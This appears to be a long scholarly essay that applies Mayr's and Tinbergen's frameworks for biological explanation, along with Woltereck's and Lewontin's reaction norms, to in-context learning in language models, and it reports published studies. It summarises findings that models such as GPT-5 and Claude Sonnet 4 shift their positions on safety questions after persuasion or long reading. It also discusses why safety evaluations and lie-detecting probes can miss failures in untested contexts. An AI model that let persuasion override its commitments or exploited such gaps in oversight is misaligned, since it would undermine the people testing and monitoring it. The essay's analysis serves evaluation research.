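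The objection defeats any argument that relies on speed alone. The best reply instead draws on a dispute about human culture that Laland and colleagues discuss in their 2013 paper. Some evolutionary psychologists compare culture to the buttons on a jukebox, because they think it selects among programs that natural selection has already supplied. Researchers who study cultural evolution think that genes leave the content of learning largely open, so biological fitness explains very little about the design of a car or a language. According to Laland and colleagues, if genes control what people learn, cultural evolution is a proximate mechanism, but if they don't, it provides a second class of ultimate explanations.

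By that standard, the important fact about "blick" is that training gave the model a tendency to use pairings it finds in the text, but training didn't determine the number. To explain why 7 is correct, one has to mention the person who made up the pairing.

However, the reply justifies less than the word "ultimate" suggests. Cultural evolution, as Laland and colleagues describe it, takes generations of teaching and innovation, in which some of what people learn survives and spreads while the rest disappears. That is how it can explain the design of an electric motor. When a model reads one prompt, there may be no competing versions of the pairing, and nothing survives the end of the conversation. This is more like one child learning one word than like the history of a language. So the reply gives a reason to treat the context as a source of content in its own right, as the content claim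 requires, but not to give a forward pass the same explanatory status as natural selection.

Defenders can still reply that the weights determine what the model will say for every possible prompt, including the one with 7 and the one with 3, so in a sense training did settle the content, as a very long list of conditional responses. But if that counts as settling it, the standard taken from culture never applies to a frozen network, whatever the network learns. A language model's weights would also already contain the correct use of every word that anyone will ever invent and explain to it, which greatly stretches the idea of what training supplied.

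## The view that two questions should become four

Mayr sorted causes into two groups, and his critics have mostly argued about where to draw the line between them. Many biologists who study behavior use four questions instead. Mayr combined two distinctions, one between how something works and why it exists, and the other between a present state and a history. The four questions separate these distinctions, which helps with "blick". One difficulty is that one of the four questions concerns development, and two different processes in a network could count as development.

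### Tinbergen's questions

Niko Tinbergen's 1963 paper *On aims and methods of ethology* set out four questions for ethology, the biological study of behavior. Three came from Julian Huxley, who had named causation, survival value and evolution as the major problems of biology. Tinbergen added ontogeny and wanted ethologists to give all four equal attention. Biologists now usually call them mechanism, function, evolutionary history and development. *Through Time and Across Traits* calls the scheme the standard analytical tool in behavioral ecology and evolutionary anthropology.

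Konner (2021), in *Nine Levels of Explanation*, asks the four questions about a white-crowned sparrow that has just sung. The mechanism is that the bird had found a territory and heard other males singing nearby, and this activated song circuits in its forebrain that surges of male hormones had enlarged. The development is that it heard its father's dialect early in life and practiced it in adolescence. The function of singing is to help the bird leave more offspring, and the evolutionary history is that its ancestors already had mating songs. These answers don't compete, since a different father would have given the bird a different dialect without changing the song's function.

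Tinbergen showed that experiments can test claims about a behavior's function. Gulls carry empty eggshells away from their nests. To test whether this protects the eggs from predators, he and his colleagues laid out gulls' eggs where crows and herring gulls hunt. The predators found an egg more easily when an empty shell lay four inches from it.

Fifty years after Tinbergen's article, Patrick Bateson and Kevin Laland kept his four questions but replaced "survival value" with "current utility". Konner reports that they pointed out that a trait's present use can differ from its original one, and that they wanted a term that implied nothing about the process behind the trait. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse objected that "current utility" allows silly answers, such as that noses are for holding up eyeglasses.

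Both terms may be useful for networks. A component that copies earlier text may have formed because it helped predict names that recur in novels, while an engineer now relies on it to find a key in a long document. Switching the component off would measure its current utility, much as the eggshell experiment did for the gulls, but it wouldn't show why training produced the component.

### The grid, and the trouble with development

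Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, sorts the four into two proximate and two evolutionary ones. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, use a similar grid, with "how" and "why" on one side and "static" and "dynamic" on the other. In plainer words:

| | Present state | History |
|---|---|---|
| **How?** | Mechanism | Development |
| **Why?** | Function | Evolutionary history |

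Mayr's distinction separates the rows, with proximate causes in the top row and ultimate causes in the bottom. His remark that ultimate causes have a history concerns the columns. Haig complained that biologists had conflated immediate and historical causes with mechanism and function, which amounts to confusing the columns with the rows. Laland and colleagues prefer Tinbergen's questions to Mayr's scheme for a related reason, that Tinbergen kept function and evolutionary history separate.

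Development is hard to place when there are only two questions. It is a history, like evolution, yet most biologists class it as proximate, along with mechanism. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* gives the reason that mechanisms and development are both malleable during an individual's lifetime. This works for a sparrow, whose lifetime runs from hatching to death. For a language model, it is much less clear what the individual is. It could be the file of weights, one copy running on a server, or a single conversation.

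Taborsky, in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, argues that development doesn't belong in the grid. A young animal's behavior has its own mechanism, effects on fitness and evolutionary past, so the other questions can be asked at each stage of development. He proposes a grid that instead crosses ultimate and proximate with phenotype (an organism's traits) and genotype. He also points out that Tinbergen called the classification "pragmatic rather than logical". Taborsky's point about development also applies to a network halfway through training. It may already handle "blick" by a cruder method than the finished network uses, and that method needs a constitutive explanation too.

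Konner adds boxes where Taborsky removes one. His nine levels fall into three groups:

- Ultimate causes are phylogeny (the line of descent), natural selection and genomics.
- Intermediate causes are maturation, the effects of sensitive periods such as the one in which a gosling imprints, and routine effects of the environment.
- Proximate causes are hormones and metabolism, neural circuits and eliciting stimuli.

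The middle group covers development. In Konner's view, Mayr had difficulty placing the warbler's genes because the genetic cause belongs partly to evolution, which produced the genome, and partly to development, which the genome guides.

Konner's levels show why a prompt is hard to classify. The father's song and the rival's song both come from outside the sparrow, but the father's song changed what the bird could sing later, while the rival's song triggered something it could already do. A "blick" prompt contains both kinds of cause. The line pairing the word with 7 is like the father's song, and the question at the end is like the rival's. The sparrow hears the two songs months apart, but the two parts of the prompt are perhaps a dozen tokens apart.

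Explanations could instead be sorted by time scale alone, without separate categories, but defenders of Mayr have good arguments against letting the speed of a process decide what kind of explanation it gives. Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen* describes a 2022 proposal by Bergman and Beehner to arrange explanations along a continuum of time scales, from changes in neurons through effects that pass between generations to evolutionary history, with current function as the result of them all. The context, the training run and the history of network design would fit easily on this continuum, but the same arguments apply to in-context learning.

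### The questions put to machines

Rahwan and colleagues wanted scientists to study algorithms as ethologists study animals, by watching how they behave in real surroundings as well as by taking them apart. Their account of mechanism includes those surroundings. How a driverless car changes lanes depends on its driving algorithm, but also on how well its sensors detect objects and how accurately it steers.

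They trace a machine's development to engineers' design choices and the particular training examples engineers expose it to. The machine may also learn from its own experience, as when a trading program picks up odd short-term strategies from the market's response to its earlier trades. They use "function" to mean what makes a machine more or less common. Profitable trading strategies, for example, spread when their developers change employers or when rivals work out how the strategies operate. Evolution covers the reuse of old parts in new settings. Early decisions about microprocessors still constrain computing, and a feature may survive because it contributed to an early success.

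Rahwan and colleagues note limits to this last comparison. Animal inheritance usually involves two parents and one transmission, while algorithms inherit more flexibly and have a designer with a goal. A software update can spread an improvement in one driverless car to millions of others. Patents and privacy laws also restrict what spreads, and they have no close parallel in organic evolution.

In this scheme, training belongs to development. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) keep it there when they reword the questions for interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. They work mainly with David Marr's three levels, which distinguish what a system computes, the steps it uses and the physical parts that carry them out, but they also suggest four questions in Tinbergen's style. The mechanism question is which internal process causes a behavior, and most interpretability research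 already addresses it. The function question is what purpose the machine serves and why developers select some features over others. The evolution question is which incentives, including market forces, shaped the dominant models. The development question is which engineering methods give the machine its behaviors and how these change over its "lifetime", with in-context learning as a possible example.

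So a single question covers both the training data and the prompt. He and colleagues don't always stick to this. In the same discussion they describe work by McCoy and others that explains language models through the task they were trained on, predicting the next word. If a model decodes a simple cipher, for instance, He and colleagues recommend asking which decoded words would be probable given the training data before looking for a cipher-decoding circuit. They call this approach "evolutionary" and contrast it with the study of humans, who have a very different evolutionary past. Training is now being compared to an animal's evolution rather than its early development.

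### Four answers about "blick"

The table applies the questions to the answer 7, with Trinity Large as the model. Development has two rows because both processes fit its usual description.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | The weights stay fixed. Attention components, probably including induction heads, match the "blick" in the question with the earlier one and bring forward the token that followed it. This raises the score of 7 above the scores of 3 and every other token, and the software picks 7. |
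| Development, as training | The network began with random weights and couldn't look anything up. Over roughly 140,000 updates on 17 trillion tokens, the training program strengthened connections that reduced the error. Some of these let the network use pairings from earlier in a text. |
| Development, as the run through the context | Before the network processed the prompt, nothing in it linked "blick" with 7 rather than 3. As it processed the pairing, its layers produced lists of numbers that carried the link, and the later tokens could draw on them. The link lasts only as long as the context does. |
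| Function | Text often repeats names and other pairings, so using them makes the next token easier to predict. That is the benefit training could favor. For the person who typed the prompt, the answer is useful because it follows a pairing that the person made up. |
| Evolutionary history | Developers built language models with attention, others reused the design because those models did well, and Arcee AI built Trinity Large on a version of it. The design gave the network a way to draw on earlier tokens, which training could then exploit. |

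The two development rows cover different questions, since swapping the numbers in the prompt would change the second but not the first. He et al. make a similar complaint about the mechanism row, observing that even if induction heads explain most in-context learning, one still wants to know why these heads accumulate during training.

### Training as evolution

The comparison with the warbler has so far treated training as evolution and the context as part of an individual's lifetime, and it can be made fairly exact. In Trinity Large's pre-training, each stretch of 8,192 tokens would be one life. The 17 trillion tokens would then make up about two billion lives, spread over roughly 140,000 generations, with one weight update between generations.

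If this analogy holds, networks should come to learn in context for the same reason animals come to learn during life, because conditions differ from one life to the next. Suppose "blick" goes with 7 in every document. The network can store the 7 in its weights. If the number changes between documents but stays the same within each one, a stored number is useless and the network must use the context to do well. In-context learning should therefore form when the training text varies in this way. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* reports experiments on this idea. The analogy also implies that what a network learns in one conversation is lost in the next, which is true of models with frozen weights.

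Natural selection describes training itself less well. Selection needs individuals that differ, but the 12,288 "animals" in each of Trinity Large's early generations had identical weights. Some did better than others only because they were given different text, and none reproduced more than another. The training program averaged the corrections from all of them and updated their shared weights.

Those corrections also carry details of each life into the next version of the weights, so Mayr's barrier between body and program holds when people use the finished model but not during training. The weights are also an unusual genome, because they store facts such as the capitals of countries, which an animal can know only by learning them.

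### Training as a lifetime

The alternative, which follows Rahwan and colleagues, treats training as the network's development. Evolution corresponds to the succession of architectures (network designs) and model versions, in which developers copy what succeeded and drop what didn't.

On this view, a new network resembles a newborn with very few instincts, though He and colleagues note that even networks with random weights can do some useful computation. The view also suggests looking for sensitive periods in training. If they exist, text seen early in training should have lasting effects that the same text doesn't have later. Engineers could test this by training a network twice from the same starting weights, with the text in a different order. The view also suggests that when models from several companies share a quirk despite being trained on different text, the cause may be a design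 they all inherited.

Comparing training to a lifetime works least well for inheritance. Young sparrows don't inherit their parents' songs and have to learn their own. Copying a trained network's file copies everything it learned, and developers can start training a new model from an old one's weights. If training is a lifetime, then inheriting what was learned, which Mayr found unthinkable in animals, is routine. It is also hard to say whose lifetime it is once training ends, since thousands of copies may be holding different conversations at once.

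The context also fits awkwardly into the four questions. It has to be classed as development along with training, although training changes the weights and processing the context doesn't. The natural way to separate them is to treat the context as an adult's short-term memory, but then processing the context starts to look like mechanism again, which is how defenders of Mayr wanted to classify it.

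### Whether the choice matters

Designers chose a network with attention, and a training program adjusted its weights. Someone then typed that "blick" goes with 7, and the network answered 7 when asked. Both pictures include these events in the same order and imply the same things about what would have happened if any one of them had been different. So for mechanism and history, the choice between the pictures changes only the labels.

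Function is different, because the two pictures imply different standards of success. If training is evolution, the counterpart of fitness is low error in predicting text, but if training is a lifetime, it is adoption by developers and customers. Suppose a prompt pairs "blick" with 7 and later, by mistake, with 3. Copying the latest pairing might be the best way to predict how such documents continue, while customers might much prefer a model that mentions the contradiction. Silent copying would then have a function by the standard of prediction but be a defect by the standard of adoption, so whether it has a function depends on which standard is used. Rahwan and colleagues give a larger example of the same difference, in which a social media site that maximizes engagement may drive its users into filter bubbles, but a site that doesn't may go out of business.

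The labels also affect how surprising a claim sounds. The steering claim, for example, is that adaptation in context changes what training later stores. If training is described as evolution, this means that learning during life redirects the evolution of a species, which biologists have long debated. If training is described as a lifetime, it means that what a pupil can already work out affects what the pupil goes on to memorize, which would surprise few teachers. An experiment on the steering claim would have the same result under either description.

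The position of Mayr's line between proximate and ultimate causes also depends on whether training is compared to evolution or to a lifetime. If training is like evolution, the line falls between training and the context, and in-context learning seems to blur it. If training is like a lifetime, training and in-context learning are both proximate, the ultimate cause of the 7 is the history of network design, and in-context learning doesn't blur the line. This second reading would protect Mayr's distinction, but it wouldn't explain the difference between what a network has stored in its weights and what it has just read. Tinbergen's "development" wouldn't separate the two either, because it covers both.

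## The view that the weights fix a range of responses

Biologists can describe how genes and environment together produce a trait without settling whether the process counts as evolution or development. They treat a genotype as fixing a function from environments to traits. On the corresponding view of networks, the weights fix a function from contexts to behavior, and in-context learning is part of what this function does. A prompt changes the network's behavior without changing its weights, just as a predator's scent can change a water flea's traits without changing its genes.

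### Woltereck's water fleas

Biologists call the function a reaction norm. The idea comes from experiments on *Daphnia*, small freshwater crustaceans that Richard Woltereck raised at a research station in Lunz, Austria, in the first decade of the twentieth century. According to Peirson, in *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm*, Woltereck wanted to refute the view that evolution proceeds in leaps by showing that selection could change a continuous trait even among animals with the same genotype. *Daphnia* suited him because they reproduce asexually, so one animal can found a line whose members share its genes.

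Woltereck took lines from different ponds and raised them at several nutrient levels. Head height varied with nutrient level, and the pattern differed between lines. He plotted relative head height against nutrient level and called each graph a phenotypic curve. In 1909 he described the *Reaktionsnorm* as the full range of traits that a genotype could produce, and each curve showed one aspect of it. Wilhelm Johannsen, whose experiments on beans and barley had been Woltereck's model, later equated the genotype with its reaction norm. Biologists today often use the term more narrowly, for a single trait over whichever environments a study covers.

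The best-known case is now the protective helmet that *Daphnia* grow, along with a tail spine, when they detect chemicals released by predators. Animals with the same genotype in safe water keep the ordinary shape and save the energy needed to grow these defenses. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* compares this to a network whose output depends on fixed weights and a changing prompt. Laforsch and Tollrian found that small-scale turbulence in the water also causes extreme helmets in the species *Daphnia cucullata*, so the helmet isn't strictly a response to predators.

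A norm can also be flat, meaning the genotype produces the same trait in every environment. In *Survival in a Varying Environment*, Lampert expects fixed traits to evolve in lakes that change predictably and plastic traits in lakes that change unpredictably.

### Two norms that cross

Suppose two lines of *Daphnia* differ in how strongly they react to predators. Let s be the strength of the chemical signal, from 0 to 10, and let h be the height of the helmet in hundredths of a millimeter. The numbers are invented:

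h_A(s) = 20 + 3s

h_B(s) = 30 + s

| Signal | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 26 | 32 |
| 5 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |

Which line has the larger helmet depends on the signal: line B does below a signal of 5, and line A does above it. The average difference, A minus B, is 2 × (average signal) − 10, so averaging doesn't remove the dependence on the signal. If four ponds in five have no predators and the fifth has a signal of 10, the average signal is 2 and B's helmets are larger by 6 on average. If the proportions are reversed, A's are larger by 6, even though the genes are the same.

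Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, based a famous warning on norms that cross. Geneticists often divided the variation in a trait into a part due to genes and a part due to environment, and some drew conclusions about what changing the environment could achieve. Lewontin replied that the division depends on which genotypes and environments are present, so this "local" analysis cannot predict what happens elsewhere. Someone who studied lines A and B only at signals from 0 to 2 would find that B always had the larger helmet, and would have no reason to expect the reversal outside that range.

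This happens with real animals. Lewontin redrew data from Dobzhansky and Spassky on how well fruit fly larvae of different genotypes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few did badly at every temperature, but most did better at some than at others, and their curves crossed repeatedly. He complained that such data were scarce, and impossible to get for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same human genotype in many environments.

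### The same function for a network

The experiment Lewontin wanted is easy to do with networks, because anyone with the weights can run them on any number of contexts, starting each time from exactly the same "genotype". Here f_W(c) denotes what a network with weights W does with context c.

Training and testing both sample f_W, but neither shows the whole function. Training changes W after each batch, so the next batch samples a slightly different function, while testing samples one function at contexts that the testers choose. Two sets of weights could have the same error on every training context and behave differently on others, and the training error alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Mayr, too, wrote in 1961 that parts of the genetic code merely specify "reaction norms", an idea close to his open programs.

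Published results with many in-context examples allow us to draw norms for two checkpoints, meaning saved versions of one network's weights. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MachineLearningLM*, took the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it further on about three million synthetic tables. They then gave both versions real classification tasks from 32 datasets. Each prompt contained some labeled rows of data and 50 rows for the model to label. The researchers removed the names of the columns, so that the model couldn't use what it knew about, say, blood pressure. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a separate model. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

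| Examples in the prompt | Original Qwen | Further-trained Qwen | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 70.0 | 59.6 |
| 128 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 58.4 |
| 512 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 58.8 |

The series starts at 8 examples. With 0 examples, nothing in the prompt would connect the numbers to the labels, so all three models should do about as well as guessing.

The two checkpoints therefore start together and then diverge, with the further-trained one ahead by 6.6 points at 8 examples and by 12.8 at 64. How much the extra training helped depends on the number of examples, even though the norms of these two checkpoints don't cross between 8 and 512 examples. The norms of o3-mini and the original Qwen do cross, so o3-mini would rank higher in a test that stopped at 64 examples and slightly lower in one that started at 128.

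Two models can also swap rank between zero examples and a few. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested base models, which have had pre-training but no later training on instructions. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, Llama-3B solved 62.08% of the problems without examples and Qwen3-8B solved 52.05%, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. With a few examples in the prompt, Llama-3B fell to 46.42% and Qwen3-8B rose to 72.40%. The paper concludes that examples help base models, but in its table the score fell in five of ten cases, two on MedCalc and three on a set of school math problems.

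More examples don't always help. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), every model's performance rose with the number of examples, peaked and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900. The effect also depends on the task. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that going from 128 to 1,024 examples improved Qwen2.5-72B's performance on two open-ended tasks but made it somewhat worse on two tasks with a fixed set of answers.

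A context has properties besides its number of examples, such as its length. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that, in one setting, replacing randomly chosen examples with ones retrieved for the problem cut accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. Using fewer retrieved examples, so that the prompt was no longer than it had been with the random ones, brought accuracy back to about 68%. A plot of accuracy against the number of examples would not have shown the effect of length.

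### Beliefs and representations that move with the context

Like accuracy, the opinions a model expresses have a norm. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured these opinions in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled up its context, and then asked the question again. In the notation used here, they compared f_W at two contexts that ended in the same question.

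In some tasks, two models from different companies debated safety questions and moral dilemmas for ten rounds, or one tried to persuade the other. GPT-5 changed its stated position after 54.7% of debates and Claude Sonnet 4 after 24.9%. When the persuading model relied on giving relevant information, the figures were 72.7% and 27.2%. These rates don't apply to questions in general, because the researchers chose safety questions on which one model complied and the other refused.

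Other tasks involved no attempt to persuade. Models read long political texts or did their own research on the web, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its answer in 27.2% of cases after reading, and GPT-5 in 13.5%. After web research, GPT-5 changed its answer in only 1.7% of cases. The researchers suggest this change was smaller because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries, which put much less of the original text into the context. The shift generally grew as the model read 5,000, 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens of conservative text, but with progressive texts it usually appeared early or not at all.

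Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice of action in 40.0% of cases and its stated views in 24.9%, while GPT-5 changed its actions less often than its views. Stated views shifted in the first few rounds of persuasion, whereas actions kept shifting in later rounds. One set of weights therefore has separate response curves for views and actions, just as Woltereck's genotypes could have separate curves for different phenotypic traits.

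To find out what in the reading caused the change, they blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. On conservative texts, Grok 4's answers shifted in 90% of cases, both with the full text and with 200 of the most relevant sentences removed. They conclude that the shift comes from the broader framing of the text and not from particular facts about the topic. The evidence for this is thin, because each percentage rests on only thirty answers, from three texts and ten topics. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of answers that shifted fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, a difference of three answers.

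A changed answer doesn't reveal what changed inside the network. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked at the lists of numbers that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, computes as it reads. They gave the 27-billion-weight version yes/no questions with an answer already attached, and fitted a simple classifier that separated the representations of factual answers from those of non-factual ones. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

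margin = Σ over q of [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

A positive margin means that the correct answers look more factual to the classifier, and a negative margin means that the wrong ones do.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, even on questions the classifier hadn't seen. But the classifier may have picked out only the answers the model was expected to give. So they refitted it on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to find a direction that stayed the same in both.

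They used the refitted classifier on a replay of a published conversation in which another model discussed its own consciousness. The margin stayed roughly constant for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The same happened when they held a similar conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was taking.

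Two science fiction stories had much less effect than the conversations. Smaller versions of Gemma also changed less, and the 4-billion-weight version hardly changed at all. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adjusts its representations to fit a role, and they resist calling this a change of belief. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish the mechanism, so role-playing is only a plausible explanation of the pattern.

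### What a safety evaluation samples

A safety evaluation runs a model on chosen contexts and counts the bad outputs, so it samples f_W. How well the results generalize to the rest of f_W depends on how the testers chose the contexts.

Suppose testers draw n contexts at random from some collection and the model never misbehaves. If its true failure rate on that collection is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 clean results, the testers can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in a thousand contexts in that collection.

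Extending this to real use takes a further assumption. Let k be the largest factor by which any context is more common in use than in the test collection. Then

failure rate in use ≤ k × failure rate in the test

If no context is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the limit rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. But if the collection contained only single questions and users hold long conversations, some contexts in use could not have appeared in the test. Then k is infinite and the test gives no limit, however large n is, which is Lewontin's warning in a different setting.

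Lewontin also described how different genotypes may produce nearly the same trait over the range of environments a species has commonly met, with differences appearing only outside that range. Biologists call this canalization. If training has a similar effect, testers should worry that two models could look equally safe on ordinary prompts, because training shaped both models' responses to them, but differ widely on unusual ones. The comparison with training is an inference, not something Lewontin discussed.

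Some results do carry over. A failure is conclusive, because the same weights given the same context will always assign the same probability to the bad output, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Strong performance shows that the model is at least that capable. A tester who gave 8 examples to the further-trained Qwen would have measured 58.4%, but the same weights could reach 75.3%. A test of a dangerous skill may likewise badly understate what the model could do with a better prompt.

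Looking inside the network to see whether a model represents its own statement as non-factual doesn't avoid the problem when the aim is to detect lies. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a classifier fitted on short prompts would be wrong late in some conversations, and their refitted classifier still failed. They also found that pushing a representation in a fixed direction could change the model's behavior in opposite ways at different points in a conversation.

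Testers can at least ask the same questions in an empty context, after a long document and after many turns of conversation, and report the result for each instead of a single number. Most contexts would still be untested, but this would show whether the result changes along the dimensions they chose to vary.

### Where the analogy strains

Woltereck could plot head height against nutrient level and get a fair picture of the response, but contexts don't vary along a single axis. With Trinity Large's vocabulary and context limit, there are 200,000⁵¹²'⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of full length, a number with about 2.7 million digits. Even 64 given examples can make up many different environments, because they can appear in about 10⁸⁹ different orders. A language model's predictions can depend on the order, so Dong and colleagues shuffled the examples five ways and combined the answers. The points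 in their table are averages over a vast family of contexts, and the choice of family affects the average.

This is a difference of degree, since an animal's surroundings can't really be reduced to one number, and the order in which it meets different conditions can matter too. One of Laforsch's papers with Tollrian concerns defenses that carry over from one generation to the next, so even the mother's environment may have to be counted. Still, biologists can often find one or two factors that account for most of a trait's variation, while nobody has a comparable short list for what a language model will say.

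A model also writes part of its own context, so two checkpoints given the same opening question will soon respond to different texts. Lewontin allowed for something similar in animals, for example if a genotype sensitive to heat seeks out cooler places. Researchers usually address this by putting both genotypes in the same environment, and Lampinen and colleagues did the equivalent when they replayed a fixed conversation. Replaying shows what a model does in a given context but not how often its own responses would lead to that context, which a safety evaluator also needs to know.

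The hardest problem is the size of the norm. Lewontin described a reaction norm as a table matching genotypes and environments to traits. If a "blick" prompt assigns a digit to each of 20 invented words and then asks about one of them, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign the digits and 20 possible questions for each, so the table has 2 × 10²¹ rows even with the words fixed. Yet one rule covers every row: find the word in the question and give the digit that followed it earlier. Anyone describing this part of f_W would state that rule rather than list the rows.

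On the labeling tasks, Dong and colleagues compared their model with a random forest, a standard method that builds many small decision trees from the labeled rows and combines their votes. With 8 examples, the model scored 58.4% and the random forest 59.1%. With 512, they scored 75.3% and 77.7%. The model was trained partly to imitate a random forest, so the similar accuracy isn't surprising, and it doesn't prove that the two work in the same way. But the most useful short description of f_W on these prompts is that it does about as well as a program that fits itself to the examples. Here the weights seem to fix a general method for getting from data to predictions. Whether carrying out that method inside a forward pass amounts to learning is a separate question.

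### Explanation or redescription

"The model answered 7 because f_W takes this prompt to 7" is true, but it explains nothing because it only restates the answer in symbols. A statement of the same form is true of a calculator, whose wiring fixes a function from key presses to displays, and of any frozen network, whether or not it learns in context. The view therefore can't settle whether in-context learning breaks Mayr's distinction, and neither could the screening-off equation.

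The view does explain some other things. If one tester ranks o3-mini above Qwen and another ranks it below, both may have measured correctly, because the norms cross. If GPT-5 takes one position on a moral dilemma in a fresh conversation and another after ten rounds of debate, "What does GPT-5 think?" has no answer until someone specifies a context. In both cases, someone asked about a function as if it were a single value.

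Predicting what a network will do in an untried context requires more than the points already measured. Extending a smooth curve through those points sometimes works. The accuracy of the further-trained Qwen kept rising in prompts of up to 131,000 tokens, although its further training had used at most 32,000. A curve can also mislead, as with the models whose performance peaked and then fell. The lookup rule for "blick" predicts better than any curve because it covers words that nobody has invented yet. But the rule describes how the network gets from prompt to answer, so it is part of a constitutive explanation, and confirming it requires examining what the network does as it processes the prompt.

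## Does a network learn during the forward pass?

The lookup rule for "blick" describes what a network does, but not when it gained the ability to do it. The content claim is that a network can gain an ability and use it in the same forward pass. The alternative is that examples in a prompt only indicate which existing ability the network should use. Better answers after a few examples fit both views, so researchers have looked for cases where their predictions differ.

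### Choosing among known tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known version of the alternative. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. In the paper's account, the hypotheses are "concepts", hidden patterns that run through training documents. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a network has to infer the pattern from the words so far.

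It can then do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word after "Marie Curie was". Biographies don't usually jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, but the examples still point to the right pattern. In symbols,

p(answer | prompt) = Σ over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

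The examples change p(concept | prompt), while the concepts themselves come from training.

Suppose a network's weights hold two rules for numbers, doubling and adding three, and doubling was 99 times as common in training. Suppose a document following either rule shows the right number 90% of the time and each of ten wrong numbers 1% of the time. If the first example in the prompt turns 2 into 5, that example is 90 times as likely under adding three as under doubling. The odds on adding three rise from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of about 48%. A second example, turning 6 into 9, raises them to 8,100:99, or nearly 99%. After only two examples, the network will turn 11 into 14. It could add three all along, and the examples only changed the odds, though it looks as if it has just learned the rule. A rule that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however many examples support it.

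Xie and colleagues proved that the network's answers become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, under assumptions that include training having covered the prompt's concept. They also generated an artificial training set of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. Networks trained on it did better when prompts contained more or longer examples. In-context learning failed on prompts generated from five new concepts.

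Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion by a different proof in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They showed that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a frozen network can pick up those tasks efficiently from examples, but it does so more by identifying a task than by learning it.

The alternative view predicts the failure on new concepts, but this failure is weak evidence about large language models. A network trained on only five concepts can do well by storing them, and nothing in its training rewards a more general method. The make-up of the training text does seem to matter. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that training distributions with heavy tails, in which extreme cases are fairly common, helped models select the right task when conditions changed but made them generalize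 worse, especially from few examples.

### Prompts with wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that models did almost as well when the examples in a prompt had random labels as when they had correct ones. If the models learned the task from the examples, wrong examples should have ruined their performance. The study covered 12 models and 26 datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and normally gave each model 16 examples. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

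The examples still helped, but for other reasons. When the researchers used random English words as labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source also lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. So the models were using the examples to identify the kind of text and the possible answers. Even without the examples, they already associated enthusiastic reviews with the word "positive".

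Min and colleagues concluded that the answer depends on what counts as learning. If learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels in the examples, their results suggest that models "do not learn new tasks at test time". If it also includes adapting to the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, then models do learn. Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. One model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases, and lost nearly 10 points on classification overall when every label was wrong.

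Testing a model on a familiar task can't show whether it can learn an unfamiliar one, though. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition, which is identifying a known task from the inputs and labels whether or not they are paired correctly, from task learning, which is picking up a new mapping from the pairs. To measure recognition, they used random labels, as Min and colleagues had. To measure learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and randomly chose a new assignment for every prompt, so the model couldn't have stored it during training. For example, 0 might stand for a positive review in one prompt and a negative one in the next. They also removed any wording that described the task.

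They tested models from three families on 16 datasets. With random labels, even small models scored well above chance, but scores barely rose with more examples or larger models. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw, while large ones improved steadily as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and Meta's 66-billion-weight OPT did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the real labels.

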